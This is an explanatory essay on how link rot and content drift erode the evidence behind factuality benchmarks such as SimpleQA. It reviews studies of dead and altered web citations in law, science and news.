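# Link rot and the decay of ground truth in factuality benchmarks

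## What does a factuality benchmark rest on, and how can its sources decay?

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions or claims that researchers use to measure how often the statements of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, are true. A typical item has four parts: a question, a gold answer, evidence, and a grader. The gold answer is the one the benchmark stores and counts as correct. The evidence is the page or passage that should show that the gold answer is true, though often the benchmark records only its web address. The grader, a person or more often a second language model, judges the tested model's response against the gold answer.

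The evidence is easy to overlook, but it ties the gold answer to the world. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that factuality needs an "oracle" outside the model to define what is true. Hallucination doesn't need one, because they define it as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. In their example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. That answer fits its training data, so it isn't a hallucination by their definition, but it is wrong because Paris had hosted the Games by then. Finding the error requires a source outside the model, which for most benchmark builders is the web.

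### Three ways of testing

In a closed-book test, the model answers from memory, without documents or search. In a supplied-text test, it answers from a passage that comes with the question. In a live-search test, the model or the grader searches the current web.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google suite that contains all three designs, plus a part on images. The closed-book part has 2,104 short questions, such as the boiling point of triphosgene, and human annotators had to find a Wikipedia article confirming each answer. The supplied-text part gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word-pieces) and tells it to use nothing else. The live-search part has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine. The designs measure quite different things. In the December 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% closed-book,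 62.1% on supplied text and 73.2% with search.

Factuality benchmarks also differ in when they depend on the web. A closed-book test needs it when someone writes an item, and again only if someone disputes the answer. A supplied-text test includes its evidence, so losing the original page does not harm the test, but the stored passage can go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) raises this problem about BoolQ, an older benchmark that puts a supporting passage before each question. A live-search test needs the web when someone writes the items and again at every run.

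### SimpleQA's rules

OpenAI released SimpleQA, a closed-book benchmark of 4,326 short questions, in October 2024. It is no longer a useful measure of the best models, but its construction is well documented. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) give the rules in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Each question must have a single, indisputable answer, so "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has to become "which city" or "which company". The answer must also not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season. Writers could not simply add "as of 2023", which the team thought contrived. Every question had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023, and at least one of four sample answers from OpenAI's models had to be wrong.

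Two hired annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, supplied the evidence for each question. The first browsed the web, wrote the question and answer, and linked to a supporting page. The second answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer and supplied one to three more links. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and their combined links covered at least two different website domains.

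Using two people and two domains does not guarantee independent sources. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, and both trainers could cite the same article. The question about the Canadian politician David Sweet's birth date lists one Wikipedia article twice, and its other sources include a page from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. An error in the article could therefore end up in the benchmark's answer.

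SimpleQA's grader is a ChatGPT model instructed to mark each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". It compares the response with the gold answer without opening the links. The tested models had no web access either, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024).

### Names for the decay

Link rot means that a cited address no longer leads to the cited resource. Content drift means that the address still works but the content has changed since somebody cited it. In *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014), Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues call both problems "reference rot", a term from their Hiberlink project on web references in scholarly articles. *Perma* (2014), a study of links in law journals and Supreme Court opinions by Jonathan Zittrain, Kendra Albert and Lawrence Lessig, defines reference rot as changed content alone and treats link rot separately. However, its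 headline counts of "reference rot" include dead links, so anyone comparing figures has to check which definition each one uses. Below, reference rot covers both link rot and content drift.

*Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) points out that a rotten link produces an error message, while a reader who lands on a drifted page cannot tell that it has drifted. The age of a citation is also a poor guide to whether the page has changed. The homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory changed almost beyond recognition between May and August 2009, around the time an article citing it was published. A table on a University of Hawaii astronomy page, cited in 1997, was identical 19 years later.

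A web server sends a status code with every response: 200 for success, 403 for refused access, 404 for "not found", and 410 for a page that is gone for good. A 404 doesn't show whether the loss is permanent. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 404 accounted for half of the broken links and 410 for only 0.6%, according to *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow* (2020).

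Some servers return an error page with a 200, the status code for success. This is called a soft 404. A visitor sees an error message or the site's homepage, but the software that requested the page records a success. In October 2026, Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random, made-up addresses on about 1,500 websites. Of the sites that responded, 13.1% returned a 200 for a page that had never existed. Some of these responses looked like ordinary content because they were homepages or product listings.

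### Five things that can happen to one item

Link rot and content drift describe what happens to a page. A benchmark's owner also needs to know what has happened to the answer, and there it helps to separate five events. Take an invented item: "How many lighthouses does the Port of Velmouth operate?" The gold answer is four. The evidence is a page on the port authority's website, which an annotator read in March 2024. (SimpleQA's reviewers should have sent this question back, since the number can change. It is also just the sort of question that slips through.)

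Suppose the port authority shuts down its website and the page vanishes. Velmouth still has four lighthouses, so the gold answer is still true, but nobody can check it at the recorded address. Another source or an archived copy might do instead, if one exists. Sometimes the material survives but the recorded address no longer leads to it. *Perma* reports that when the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved from the United Nations website to its own domain, the old links to individual documents all began to lead to the tribunal's new homepage.

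Somebody may also rewrite the page as an advertisement for boat tours and leave out the number. The answer is still true, but readers can no longer confirm it there. Because the link works, a reader who never saw the old version may well conclude that the annotator made the number up. It is worse if the new text mentions "five lights" because its writer included a harbour beacon, since the page then appears to conflict with the gold answer even though nothing in Velmouth has changed. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting caused a real discrepancy of this kind when it updated the number of stations on its website without dating the change. A 2009 Supreme Court opinion had cited the page for the earlier figure.

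A page can also become unreachable without changing, for example behind a login or a bot filter. The gold answer is still true, but not everyone can check it. The port's staff can, a person with an ordinary browser perhaps can, and an automated grader cannot. The problem may also be temporary, as it was for thousands of US government pages that went offline during the shutdown of late 2013. In Zhang's measurements, 21.5% of all pages refused a simple automated request, but an automated full browser received a 200 response from 43.5% of those pages, though not always the content. A benchmark's owner who records a page as "blocked" should therefore also record which kinds of visitor were blocked. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) dropped questions from its revision of SimpleQA because publishers restricted AI crawlers.

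Suppose the port decommissions a lighthouse in 2025, leaving three. The gold answer was correct in March 2024 but is now the wrong answer to the question, which makes it a stale label. If the port authority updates its page, the content drift is useful because it lets anyone discover the problem. If the page stays the same, checking the gold answer against it gives the wrong result, because the link works, the text has not changed, and the page agrees with the gold answer even though both are out of date. Asking how many lighthouses the port operated in March 2024 would have avoided this problem. For the search part of FACTS, Cheng and colleagues had three raters judge whether each answer was likely to change within five years, and they kept only questions that all three thought stable. That filter is sensible, but it relies on a forecast that covers only five years.

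Last, the original source may have been wrong all along. The port's page included a retired lightship in its count of lighthouses. Velmouth never had more than three, so the gold answer of four was false from the start. The page is still online and still gives four, so only a second source can expose the mistake, and only if it does not copy the first. Wei and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, for which History.com and Wikipedia give different dates. Bang and colleagues found incorrect gold answers in TruthfulQA, an older and much-used benchmark.

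SimpleQA's rules help with only some of these events. Requiring answers that don't change over time deals with changes in the world. The second trainer and second domain give some protection against a bad source, and provide another address if one page goes offline. No rule preserves a page as the trainer saw it, because the dataset stores addresses rather than copies.

### False and uncheckable

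Automated citation checks often fail to distinguish these events. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a "Link Works" test that gives a zero to a missing page, a refused request and a timeout alike. The test is a fair measure of whether a reader can follow a link today, but it cannot separate a vanished page from a blocked one. The grading instructions in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) go further and give a zero to facts that are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable", so a false claim gets the same score as an uncheckable one. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) handles a similar case more carefully, recording a citation as unevaluable when the cited government website had ceased to exist.

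The merging can change results a good deal. Zhang rechecked the sources behind 6,156 claim-citation pairs in ExpertQA, a 2023 dataset of expert-checked answers. For 11.0% of the pairs, the address was dead. Another 36.4% failed with a visible error, such as a block or timeout, and 12.2% returned a 200 status without usable content. A simple automated reader could check the remaining 40.5%. Among pairs whose source had supported the claim in 2023, 21.9% seemed to have lost that support if every 200 response counted as the cited page, and 5.8% if only usable pages counted. A language model judged the support, so some of the gap may come from its errors. Most of the apparent loss of support came from error pages, block pages and empty page frames, and the claims citing those sources may all be true.

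A dead link removes evidence that could settle a dispute about an answer, but it does not make the answer false. If Michio Sugeno received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, according to one SimpleQA item, that remains true even if every web page about the award disappears. SimpleQA's quality check shows how useful such evidence can be. Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The team reviewed those 56 by hand. Fifteen were the grader's mistakes, seven were incomplete answers, and six contradicted the source the trainer cited. The remaining 28 exposed real faults in the benchmark, such as ambiguous questions and conflicts between reputable sources, and from these the team estimated an error rate of about 3%.

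If somebody repeated the exercise after the source pages had disappeared, the grader would still mark the same 56 answers wrong and every model's score would stay the same, because the grader never opened those pages. But when two people gave different answers, nobody could check whether a trainer had misread a source or two sources conflicted.

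## How many cited web pages stop showing what was cited?

How soon a benchmark's owner runs into that problem depends on how fast cited pages disappear. The most careful counts come from law, because legal footnotes are usually precise enough for a reader to tell what the linked page should show. These counts are old, though. The fullest survey of the US Supreme Court's links dates from 2013, and there seems to be no newer one.

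### Two counts of the Supreme Court's links

Liebler and Liebert (2013), in *Something Rotten in the State of Legal Citation*, searched a legal database for every website the Supreme Court had cited, from the first in 1996 to the end of the 2009–10 term. They found 430 citations in 144 cases, and 29% of the links were invalid. Government links failed about as often as the rest, though Liebler and Liebert had expected them to last better. PDF files did no better than ordinary pages, and older citations weren't clearly more likely to fail than recent ones.

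Liebler and Liebert counted only links that led to an error page. In June 2013 Zittrain, Albert and Lessig collected 555 links from the Court's opinions, including two further terms, and added a second step. First a program requested each address and recorded the status code, and 353 of the 555 returned a 200. Then research assistants opened those 353 pages and compared each with the footnote that cited it. Only 277 still showed the cited material. That is 49.9% of all 555 links, so 50.1% had rotted. (The paper gives 49.9% as the share that had rotted, which looks like a slip and makes no practical difference.)

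The status check alone would have given a result of 36%. The other 14 percentage points came from 76 pages that passed the check. Of these, 32 redirected the visitor somewhere else, 29 were soft 404s, and three were blank. The assistants marked only five as updated. So they mostly found dead links that the status check had missed, and very little content drift. This doesn't show that drift was rare, though, because the assistants had only the footnote and no copy of the page as the justice had seen it.

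These figures describe the live web. Readers of recent U.S. Supreme Court opinions may still be able to see what was cited, because the Court's *Online Sources Cited in Opinions* now offers PDF copies of the web material the Court could capture.

### The figure of 70%

Zittrain, Albert and Lessig also tested the links in three Harvard law journals and reported that more than 70% no longer produced the cited information. That figure is probably too high, but people still repeat it. The North Carolina Bar Association (2025) gave it to its members without qualification.

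The problem is how the team chose which links to check by hand. They had collected 13,697 links in September 2012 and recorded a status code for each. They then drew a separate random sample for each code, large enough for a 5% margin of error. This method works well for measuring how reliable each code is, but it heavily overrepresents broken links. For the *Harvard Law Review*, the assistant checked 350 links with a 200 code, 308 with a 404, 187 with no response from the server, 87 with a 403 or 400, and every link with a rarer code. Links with a 200 code made up 65% of the journal's links but at most 38% of the sample.

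The paper then reports that 27% to 34% of the whole sample, depending on the journal, still showed the cited material. It calls this "much lower than expected" and mentions no weighting. Multiplying the share of all links that returned a 200 by the share of those pages that still showed the material gives a fairer estimate. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's tables and do not appear in the paper.

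| Journal | Links | Returned a 200 | Of these, still showed the material | Intact | Rotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harvard Human Rights Journal* | 2,358 | 59.9% | 64.4% | 38.5% | 61.5% |
| *Harvard Law Review* | 5,911 | 65.2% | 67.7% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* | 5,428 | 66.8% | 65.5% | 43.8% | 56.2% |

(The paper's text and one of its tables disagree about which status figures belong to which of the last two journals. The sample sizes fit the text, so the table here follows it. The other reading moves the results by about a point.)

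These estimates may slightly overstate link rot, because they count every link that returned an error code as lost. The paper's 34% for the law and technology journal is too high to have come only from links that returned a 200 code, so the assistant must have found the cited material at dozens of addresses that had given the program an error. That means somewhat over half of the links had rotted.

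### How loss grows with age

Each of these surveys checked links of many ages once. The Chesapeake Project, a joint archive of four law libraries, rechecked the same links every year, which is more useful for anyone with a fixed list of sources. Its librarians saved copies of online legal and policy documents and drew a random sample of 579 from 2007. Liebler and Liebert report that 8.3% of the sampled addresses had failed in 2008, 14.3% in 2009, 27.6% in 2010, 30.4% in 2011 and 37.7% in 2012. According to Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 44% of the addresses in the project's original collection no longer worked by 2013.

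The number of dead addresses rose by 77 between the 2009 and 2010 checks, but by only 16 in the following year. This may be because documents share websites, so a single reorganisation can break many addresses at once. The librarians picked documents they thought worth keeping, so the sample may not resemble what a law professor or an annotator would cite.

The largest survey of page loss by page age is the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, and tried to open them in October and November 2023. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, as were 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023, which were mostly about seven months old. Across all years, a quarter of the pages were gone.

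A page's risk therefore seems highest early on. Older pages also haven't always fared worse, since 26% of pages from 2017 were lost, compared with 32% of pages from 2019. Medical and science journals show the same early losses. Liebler and Liebert cite a study of three such journals in which 3.8% of web references had stopped working three months after publication, 10% after 15 months and 13% after 27 months. When the law librarian Mary Rumsey tested web addresses in law review articles in June 2001, 38% of those in articles from that year already didn't work. Perhaps many of them were mistyped or badly chosen.

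Newer data give a reason to distrust the "half-lives" in the older literature. An estimate from the early 2000s, repeated by Liebler and Liebert, puts the half-life of random web pages at two years and that of legal citations at 1.4 years. Chapekis and colleagues could still reach 62% of their 2013 pages in 2023, whereas a two-year half-life would have left about 3%. Their lenient definition of a working page explains some of the gap, but surely not a factor of twenty.

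Age also helps to explain why two studies of news sites found such different rates of broken links. A 2021 study of the *New York Times*, summarised by the North Carolina Bar Association, found a quarter of more than 2.2 million links broken. It covered everything from the launch of the paper's website in 1996 to mid-2019. Chapekis and colleagues found only 5% of links broken on news sites, but they used pages that a crawler had collected in spring 2023, and many of the links on those pages were presumably recent.

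### Links, pages and whole articles

What a study counts can change its result as much as the age of the links does. Chapekis and colleagues checked just over a million links in the reference sections of about 50,000 English Wikipedia articles. They found that 11% of the links were dead and that 54% of the articles had at least one dead link. The second figure is higher because an article can have many links. If each link has an 11% chance of being dead, an article with four references, the median, has a 37% chance of containing at least one dead link. A long article with a hundred references will nearly always contain one.

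The best-known result about scientific articles is that one in five suffers from reference rot. Klein and colleagues started from more than 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012, taken from the preprint server arXiv, the publisher Elsevier and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They ignored links to other journal articles, which have their own system of permanent identifiers, and kept 1.06 million links to everything else, such as project websites, software and blogs. A program requested each address and retried the failures two weeks later.

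Klein and Van de Sompel (2015), in *The Digital Scholar*, summarise a study of links in articles from arXiv, Elsevier and PubMed Central. Among links in articles from 2012, 13% were dead in the arXiv set, 22% in Elsevier and 14% in PubMed Central. For articles from 2005, the shares were 18%, 41% and 36%. The research team suspected that the differences came partly from the kinds of site each field cites, because arXiv articles rarely linked to a group of domains that earlier studies had found prone to rot.

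The figures "one in five articles" and "seven in ten" differ from these because they count articles the team called "infected". The team searched six web archives for a snapshot of each cited page taken within 14 days of the article's publication, and found none for about 75% of links. An article was infected if any of its web links was dead or had no such snapshot. An article whose links all work therefore still counts as infected if even one of the cited pages has no snapshot from that period.

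Missing snapshots account for nearly all the infections. In the arXiv set for 2004, 7,836 articles had web links of the relevant kind. Of these, 2,281 had a dead link, 4,946 lacked a timely snapshot, and 4,981 were infected, so counting dead links added only 35 articles. For 2012 the team estimated that 20% of all science articles were infected, or 70% of those that cited the web at all. These are fair estimates of how often a reader can't be sure of recovering everything an author saw, but they greatly overstate how often pages vanish.

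Newer scholarship still relies on figures this old. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites *Scholarly Context Not Found* and a 2017 study of doctoral theses in which 23% of the web references were dead.

### What counts as gone

Chapekis and colleagues deliberately used a narrow definition of inaccessible, counting a page only if its domain no longer existed or the server returned one of nine status codes, such as 404 or 410. They counted soft 404s, blocked requests and most timeouts as accessible, so their 38% is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

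Status codes undercount lost pages because some addresses still load after the cited content is gone. In October 2026 Zhang tested the 4,795 addresses behind the ExpertQA pairs. By status code, 11.8% were dead. Adding soft 404s (error pages that return a success code) and parked domains (unused addresses, often filled with advertising) raised the share to 16.0%, so the status check missed about a quarter of the losses. It missed 27% in the Supreme Court survey, and the reweighted figures for the Harvard journals imply that it missed about 35% to 40% there. Zhang also cites a 2004 estimate that about 29% of dead links were soft. If a status check also missed a quarter of the losses among Pew's pages from 2013, the true share lost would be about half instead of 38%. This is only a guess, because nobody has opened those pages to check.

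Counting every failed request as a dead page overstates the loss. 0.mk's *Where did the old web go?* (2026) is a company's blog post about its own link-shortening service, which was used mostly in Macedonia. In August 2026 the company followed 655,178 links that users had shortened between 2009 and 2014, and 76.7% did not load. Some of those pages were still up but blocked automated requests. About 6% of distinct addresses returned a 403 (forbidden) or a 429 (too many requests). Counting those as alive still gives about 73% lost, roughly twice Pew's figure for pages of similar age.

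Much of the remaining difference must come from the kinds of pages linked. The shortened links led to local news, personal blogs, photo hosts and forums, and one batch from 2011 contained 83,398 of these links. Over half of the links failed because the company's program could not connect. In Pew's sample, by contrast, 16% of pages had disappeared from websites that still worked, while 9% had disappeared along with their whole domain. The 0.mk figure is useful mainly as a warning about small, informal sites, and I would not apply it to anything else.

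### Why pages disappear

Pew's split suggests that pages usually disappear because their owners delete or move them while the rest of the site stays up. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that "Hosts control URLs", and owners have little reason to consider the people who cited their pages. Liebler and Liebert's reasons for removing material include copyright, fear of lawsuits and lack of interest in maintaining it. Much of the breakage is an unintended result of reorganising a site. After an overhaul of the White House website, links to press releases from the early 2000s all led to the press office's homepage.

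When somebody else takes over a domain, a cited link can pass a status check even though the original page is gone. This happened to a page at ssnat.com that Justice Samuel Alito cited in a 2011 opinion about violent video games. The site disappeared, and after the address changed hands, visitors found a message congratulating them on not having cited it in a Supreme Court opinion.

Other citations are faulty from the start or become faulty when copied. Liebler and Liebert found that Westlaw, a legal database, put a space after every full stop in a web address, which breaks the link for anyone who pastes it into a browser. One opinion from 2006 gave a series of menu choices inside a commercial database instead of an ordinary web address, and those choices later stopped leading to the source.

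The evidence that government pages are safe to cite was never very good, though benchmark writers are likely to assume they are. Government links did no better than others in the Supreme Court's opinions, and more than half of the Chesapeake addresses on US government and military domains had failed by 2013. Pew found that only 6% of the links on government pages were broken in 2023, but most links on those pages led to other pages on the same site, and a site's owner can easily keep such links up to date.

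Liebler and Liebert point out that each new president replaces the entire White House website. James Jacobs, a government information librarian at Stanford, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that broken addresses "happen all the time" when administrations change. The removals in early 2025 were larger and more deliberate. Within days, more than 8,000 pages disappeared from over a dozen US government websites as agencies carried out orders against diversity programmes and "gender ideology". The pages included information about vaccines, veterans' care, hate crimes and scientific research, according to the *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Thousands of government web pages have been taken down* (2025).

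The figure of 8,000 comes without a total, so it gives no rate of loss. It also leaves out pages that stayed up with altered text, as WS-DL's *Establishing a Baseline by Administration for the Takedown of US Government Webpages* (2025) notes. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network that monitors federal websites, found 632 important changes to environmental pages in the first 100 days of the 2025 administration and 371 in the same period of 2017. EDGI counted a change as important if it significantly altered a page's content, focus or links, so the count covers more than removals. WBHM's *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term* (2025) reports that EDGI was monitoring only 4,429 pages in 2025, compared with more than 25,000 in 2017. That is about 14 changes per 100 monitored pages, up from 1.5, though the shorter list may well have concentrated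 on the pages most at risk. EDGI's *Climate of Suppression* (2025) reports that by the middle of February 2025 no federal agency still had a public web page on environmental justice.

An average rate of loss can be a poor guide to when a benchmark's sources will disappear. A benchmark with two hundred questions about public health might lose almost no government sources for three years and then lose a large share of them in one weekend.

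### From these surveys to benchmark sources

Of these collections, ExpertQA is the most similar to a factuality benchmark's list of sources, and its addresses were about three years old when Zhang tested them. The range of 11.8% to 16.0% is therefore the best starting point for a benchmark of similar age, but it may not apply directly. Some of ExpertQA's sources came from Google searches and others from Sphere, a stored collection of web pages. A simple automated reader could get usable content for 45% to 47% of the claim-source pairs from Google, and for 33% of those from Sphere. Most of the unreadable pages in both groups were blocked or failing rather than known to be dead, but the gap shows how much the results depend on where the annotators looked for sources.

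The share of questions affected also depends on how many links each question has. Suppose each question has two sources and each source has a 16% chance of being gone. If the losses were independent, 29% of the questions would be missing at least one source, and fewer than 3% would be missing both. A benchmark's owner could honestly report either number. Real losses are not independent, since two pages from agencies under the same government may disappear together.

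Most SimpleQA questions have Wikipedia among their sources, and Wikipedia articles disappear much less often than the headline figures suggest. Chapekis and colleagues drew 50,000 Wikipedia articles from a list made in May 2023, and only 50 had been removed by the time they collected the pages that autumn. Their figure of 11% for dead links refers to the references in those articles. It may understate how many sources have disappeared, since bots have been replacing dead links with archived copies since 2015, according to *MegaWika 2* (2025), a dataset of Wikipedia articles and the pages they cite. *MegaWika 2* also found signs that the cited sources were gradually becoming inaccessible. A checker who opens a SimpleQA link to Wikipedia will therefore almost always find an article, but it may no longer have the wording that the annotator read, and tracing its claim to the original source will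 be harder.

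## How often does a page change while its address still works?

Content drift produces no error message, and Zittrain, Albert and Lessig describe it in *Perma* as the hardest form of rot to catch. Detecting it requires a copy of the page from around the time of the citation, and usually nobody saved one.

### A million references and their old copies

Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by using existing copies from web archives. They started with the 1.06 million web references that Klein and colleagues had collected from science articles. They didn't know when each author had visited the page, so they used the article's publication date instead. In August 2015 they searched 19 web archives for two snapshots of each page, the last one before that date and the first one after it. If the text was the same in both, they assumed that the page hadn't changed in between and that either snapshot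 showed what the author had cited.

They could retrieve both snapshots for 680,136 references and extract text to compare for 648,253. They scored each pair on four measures of text similarity and accepted it only if all four scores were perfect. That left 313,591 references, or about 30% of the original million. To check whether this standard was too strict, they applied it to 120,734 pairs for which the page's own server had marked both snapshots as the same version. Of these, 98.9% got four perfect scores.

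No archive had a snapshot for 14% of all references, and another 15% had snapshots only from before or only from after the publication date. For 32%, snapshots existed from both before and after, but their text differed. Those pages changed between the two snapshots, so nobody can now say which version the author read.

The team then requested the live version of the 313,591 pages. About 21% returned nothing. After dropping pages that had changed file type or had no readable text, the team compared 241,091 with their old snapshots. Of these, 57,026 were identical and 184,065, or 76%, had drifted. Among references in articles from 2012, about a quarter still led to an unchanged page three years later. For articles from 2003 to 2005, the share was about a tenth or less.

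This sample probably over-represents stable pages, because a page edited every week will seldom have two identical snapshots. The share of all cited pages that have drifted, by this definition, may therefore be higher than 76%.

### What a similarity score picks up

The problem lies in how the team defined one of the four measures, the Jaccard coefficient. They applied it to the set of distinct characters in each text, ignoring order and repeats. The score is the number of characters that occur in both texts, divided by the number that occur in either, times 100.

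Suppose the invented port authority's whole page reads "Velmouth has 4 lighthouses. Updated 2021." It contains 21 different characters: 15 letters (counting capitals separately), a space, a full stop, and the digits 4, 2, 0 and 1. If the webmaster changes the year to 2023, the 1 disappears and a 3 appears. If the port loses a lighthouse and the webmaster changes the 4 to a 3, the 4 disappears and a 3 appears, so the two edits get the same score.

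| Edit to the page | Characters in both versions | Characters in either version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Updated 2021" becomes "Updated 2023" | 20 | 22 | 90.9 |
| "4 lighthouses" becomes "3 lighthouses" | 20 | 22 | 90.9 |
| "4 lighthouses" becomes "2 lighthouses" | 20 | 21 | 95.2 |

The result in the last row is worse. Halving the number of lighthouses counts as a smaller change than a new footer, because the page already has a 2 in its date and the edit introduces no new character.

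The other measures miss different changes. The Sørensen–Dice coefficient compares the same sets of characters but usually gives slightly higher scores. Simhash condenses short runs of text into a 64-bit fingerprint and counts the matching bits, so it responds to word order. Cosine similarity compares the texts' most distinctive words. Jones and colleagues give the example of "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds", which get a perfect score on every measure except Simhash. They average the four scores to even out some of these differences, but the average still doesn't reflect which word on the page answers a question.

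Footers can distort similarity scores on real pages too. Jackson (2015), in *Ten years of the UK web archive*, compared two versions of a page from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service on treatments. The logo and a little of the main text had changed. The similarity score was only 50%, largely because a misconfigured server had pasted a copy of part of the page into the footer of the archived version.

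That page was an illustration in a larger study of the UK Web Archive, which people often cite for how fast the web changes. According to Jones and colleagues, Jackson sampled 1,000 archived addresses for each year from 2004 to 2013. Jackson reports that 40% of the two-year-old addresses had gone, and 60% had either gone or become unrecognisable. Drift therefore accounts for about 20% of the two-year-old addresses, or a third of those that still worked. Jones and colleagues give the same two figures but also describe around 40% as "unrecognizably different", which is too high for the combined total to be 60%.

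Even Jackson's figure may be too high, because his fingerprinting method, Spamsum, needs more than four kilobytes of text to give meaningful results. Jones and colleagues tried Spamsum but dropped it because about 70% of their comparisons involved shorter texts and its scores were often very different from those of the other measures.

### Changed text and lost support

So the 76% is the share of pages whose extracted text had changed at all. Klein and Van de Sompel (2017), two members of the team, similarly describe the content as having changed "to some degree" in their summary, *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting*. A 2017 study of doctoral theses, cited in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, found less content drift, at about 50%.

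Jones and colleagues mention a 2008 study of the structural elements that make up a web page, such as its headings and boxes. The median survival rate of these elements was 63% after five weeks and 11% after a year. At those rates, few pages would be expected to go a year unchanged.

If an average similarity score above 80 counts as a match, 60% to 70% of the references from 2012 still led to a matching page in 2015, depending on the collection, compared with a quarter that led to identical pages. This threshold is generous because any two long English pages contain nearly all the same letters, digits and punctuation marks, so two of the four measures will score highly even when the pages are unrelated.

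Jones and colleagues respond to the worry about trivial edits by noting that cosine similarity, the measure closest to meaning, shows the same trend as the other measures. That is a fair reply to the claim that only footers changed, but it doesn't show that the cited facts had gone. About a third of the million references led to a site's homepage, and the most common one, with 6,697 references, was the homepage of R, a free programming language for statistics. A scientist who cites that page to say which software they used loses nothing when the news on it changes. Jones and colleagues concede that drift may matter less for such references, and they didn't try to separate them out.

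Human readers report far fewer changes. In the Supreme Court survey, research assistants marked only 5 of 353 working links as updated. For the three Harvard journals in *Perma*, they gave that label to 0%, 6% and 8% of the working links they opened. Jones and colleagues compare their 76% with a drift rate of "around 50%" for the Supreme Court, which is mostly link rot. This understates the gap between the two studies, because only about 1% of the working Supreme Court links were marked as updated.

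Neither end of that range is much use to a benchmark's owner, because the text comparison counts every new copyright date, and the assistants, who had no old copies, could easily miss a revision. The owner needs to know whether the page still supports one particular claim. To find out, somebody has to keep the passage the annotator relied on, look for its counterpart on the current page, and judge whether a reader could still get the gold answer from it. It is also useful to record whether the new text omits the answer or gives a different one.

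Zhang did most of this for the sources in ExpertQA. A language model compared each claim with the evidence passage stored in 2023, and then with the best-matching 4,000 characters of the page as it stood in October 2026. In 981 pairs of claim and source, the page was usable and the old passage supported the claim. The current page no longer supported the claim in 57 of these pairs, which is the 5.8% mentioned earlier.

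The figure is the best available for this purpose, but it is rough. ExpertQA's citations came from four answer systems, and the share of lost support ranged from 3.8% for one to 10.3% for another, with as few as six cases behind a percentage. The model also judged support strictly. By Zhang's numbers, it accepted the stored passage in only about two fifths of the usable pairs, even though ExpertQA had recorded every selected claim as at least partly supported. It may therefore also have rejected current pages that a person would accept. It is also unknown whether the blocked and broken pages would have supported their claims.

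### Updates, corrections and quiet alterations

When a page stops supporting a claim, its owner may have corrected a mistake, updated the text to reflect a change in the world, or changed it for some other reason. The same checking software would flag the page in all three cases.

Routine updates can make a page unreliable for checking a claim within hours. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checks the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results against the pages they cite. The crawler saved those pages some time after Google had produced each summary. For queries about the weather or school closures, the page could change in between, and the verifier would then mark a correct claim as wrong. The researchers therefore used a list of keywords to find and remove 25 such summaries, containing 248 claims. They admit the list may have caught too many or too few.

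In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues saved 608,723 online news articles right after publication and compared them with the versions online at the end of the nine-month study. The text of 27% had changed, usually within the first couple of days. The paper's examples date from 2022.

To see whether the changes mattered, the team gave 500 changed paragraphs from each publisher to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and asked whether the new version followed from the old. At most publishers, between 15% and 25% of the paragraphs failed this test, though the full range was from 13% at The Blaze to 42% at One America News. A paragraph could fail without either version being false, for example if an editor added a new quotation.

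An article on the war in Ukraine first reported that Russian officials were moving some 60,000 people from Kherson to the western side of the Dnipro river. A later version changed "western" to "eastern", which was correct because the city of Kherson lies on the western bank. An annotator who had read the earlier version would have stored a wrong answer. The one-word edit would barely change most similarity scores.

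The other example is a *New York Times* article on interest rates. It originally gave the average rate on 30-year fixed mortgages as of March 10, which was 3.85%. The *Times* removed the paragraph with that rate when it updated the article about two months later. The rate for that week is a fixed historical fact, but readers can no longer check it against the article.

The *Times* gave no sign of the removal apart from a new timestamp. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues call an unmarked change a "stealth edit". They found a notice on only 40% of the changed articles, and most of those notices were only an "updated" label. *Guardian* readers had to click on the timestamp to see that an article had changed. On average, fewer than 5% of changed articles carried an editor's note or an explicit correction. A benchmark's owner therefore can't count on publishers to explain why a source no longer matches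 the gold answer.

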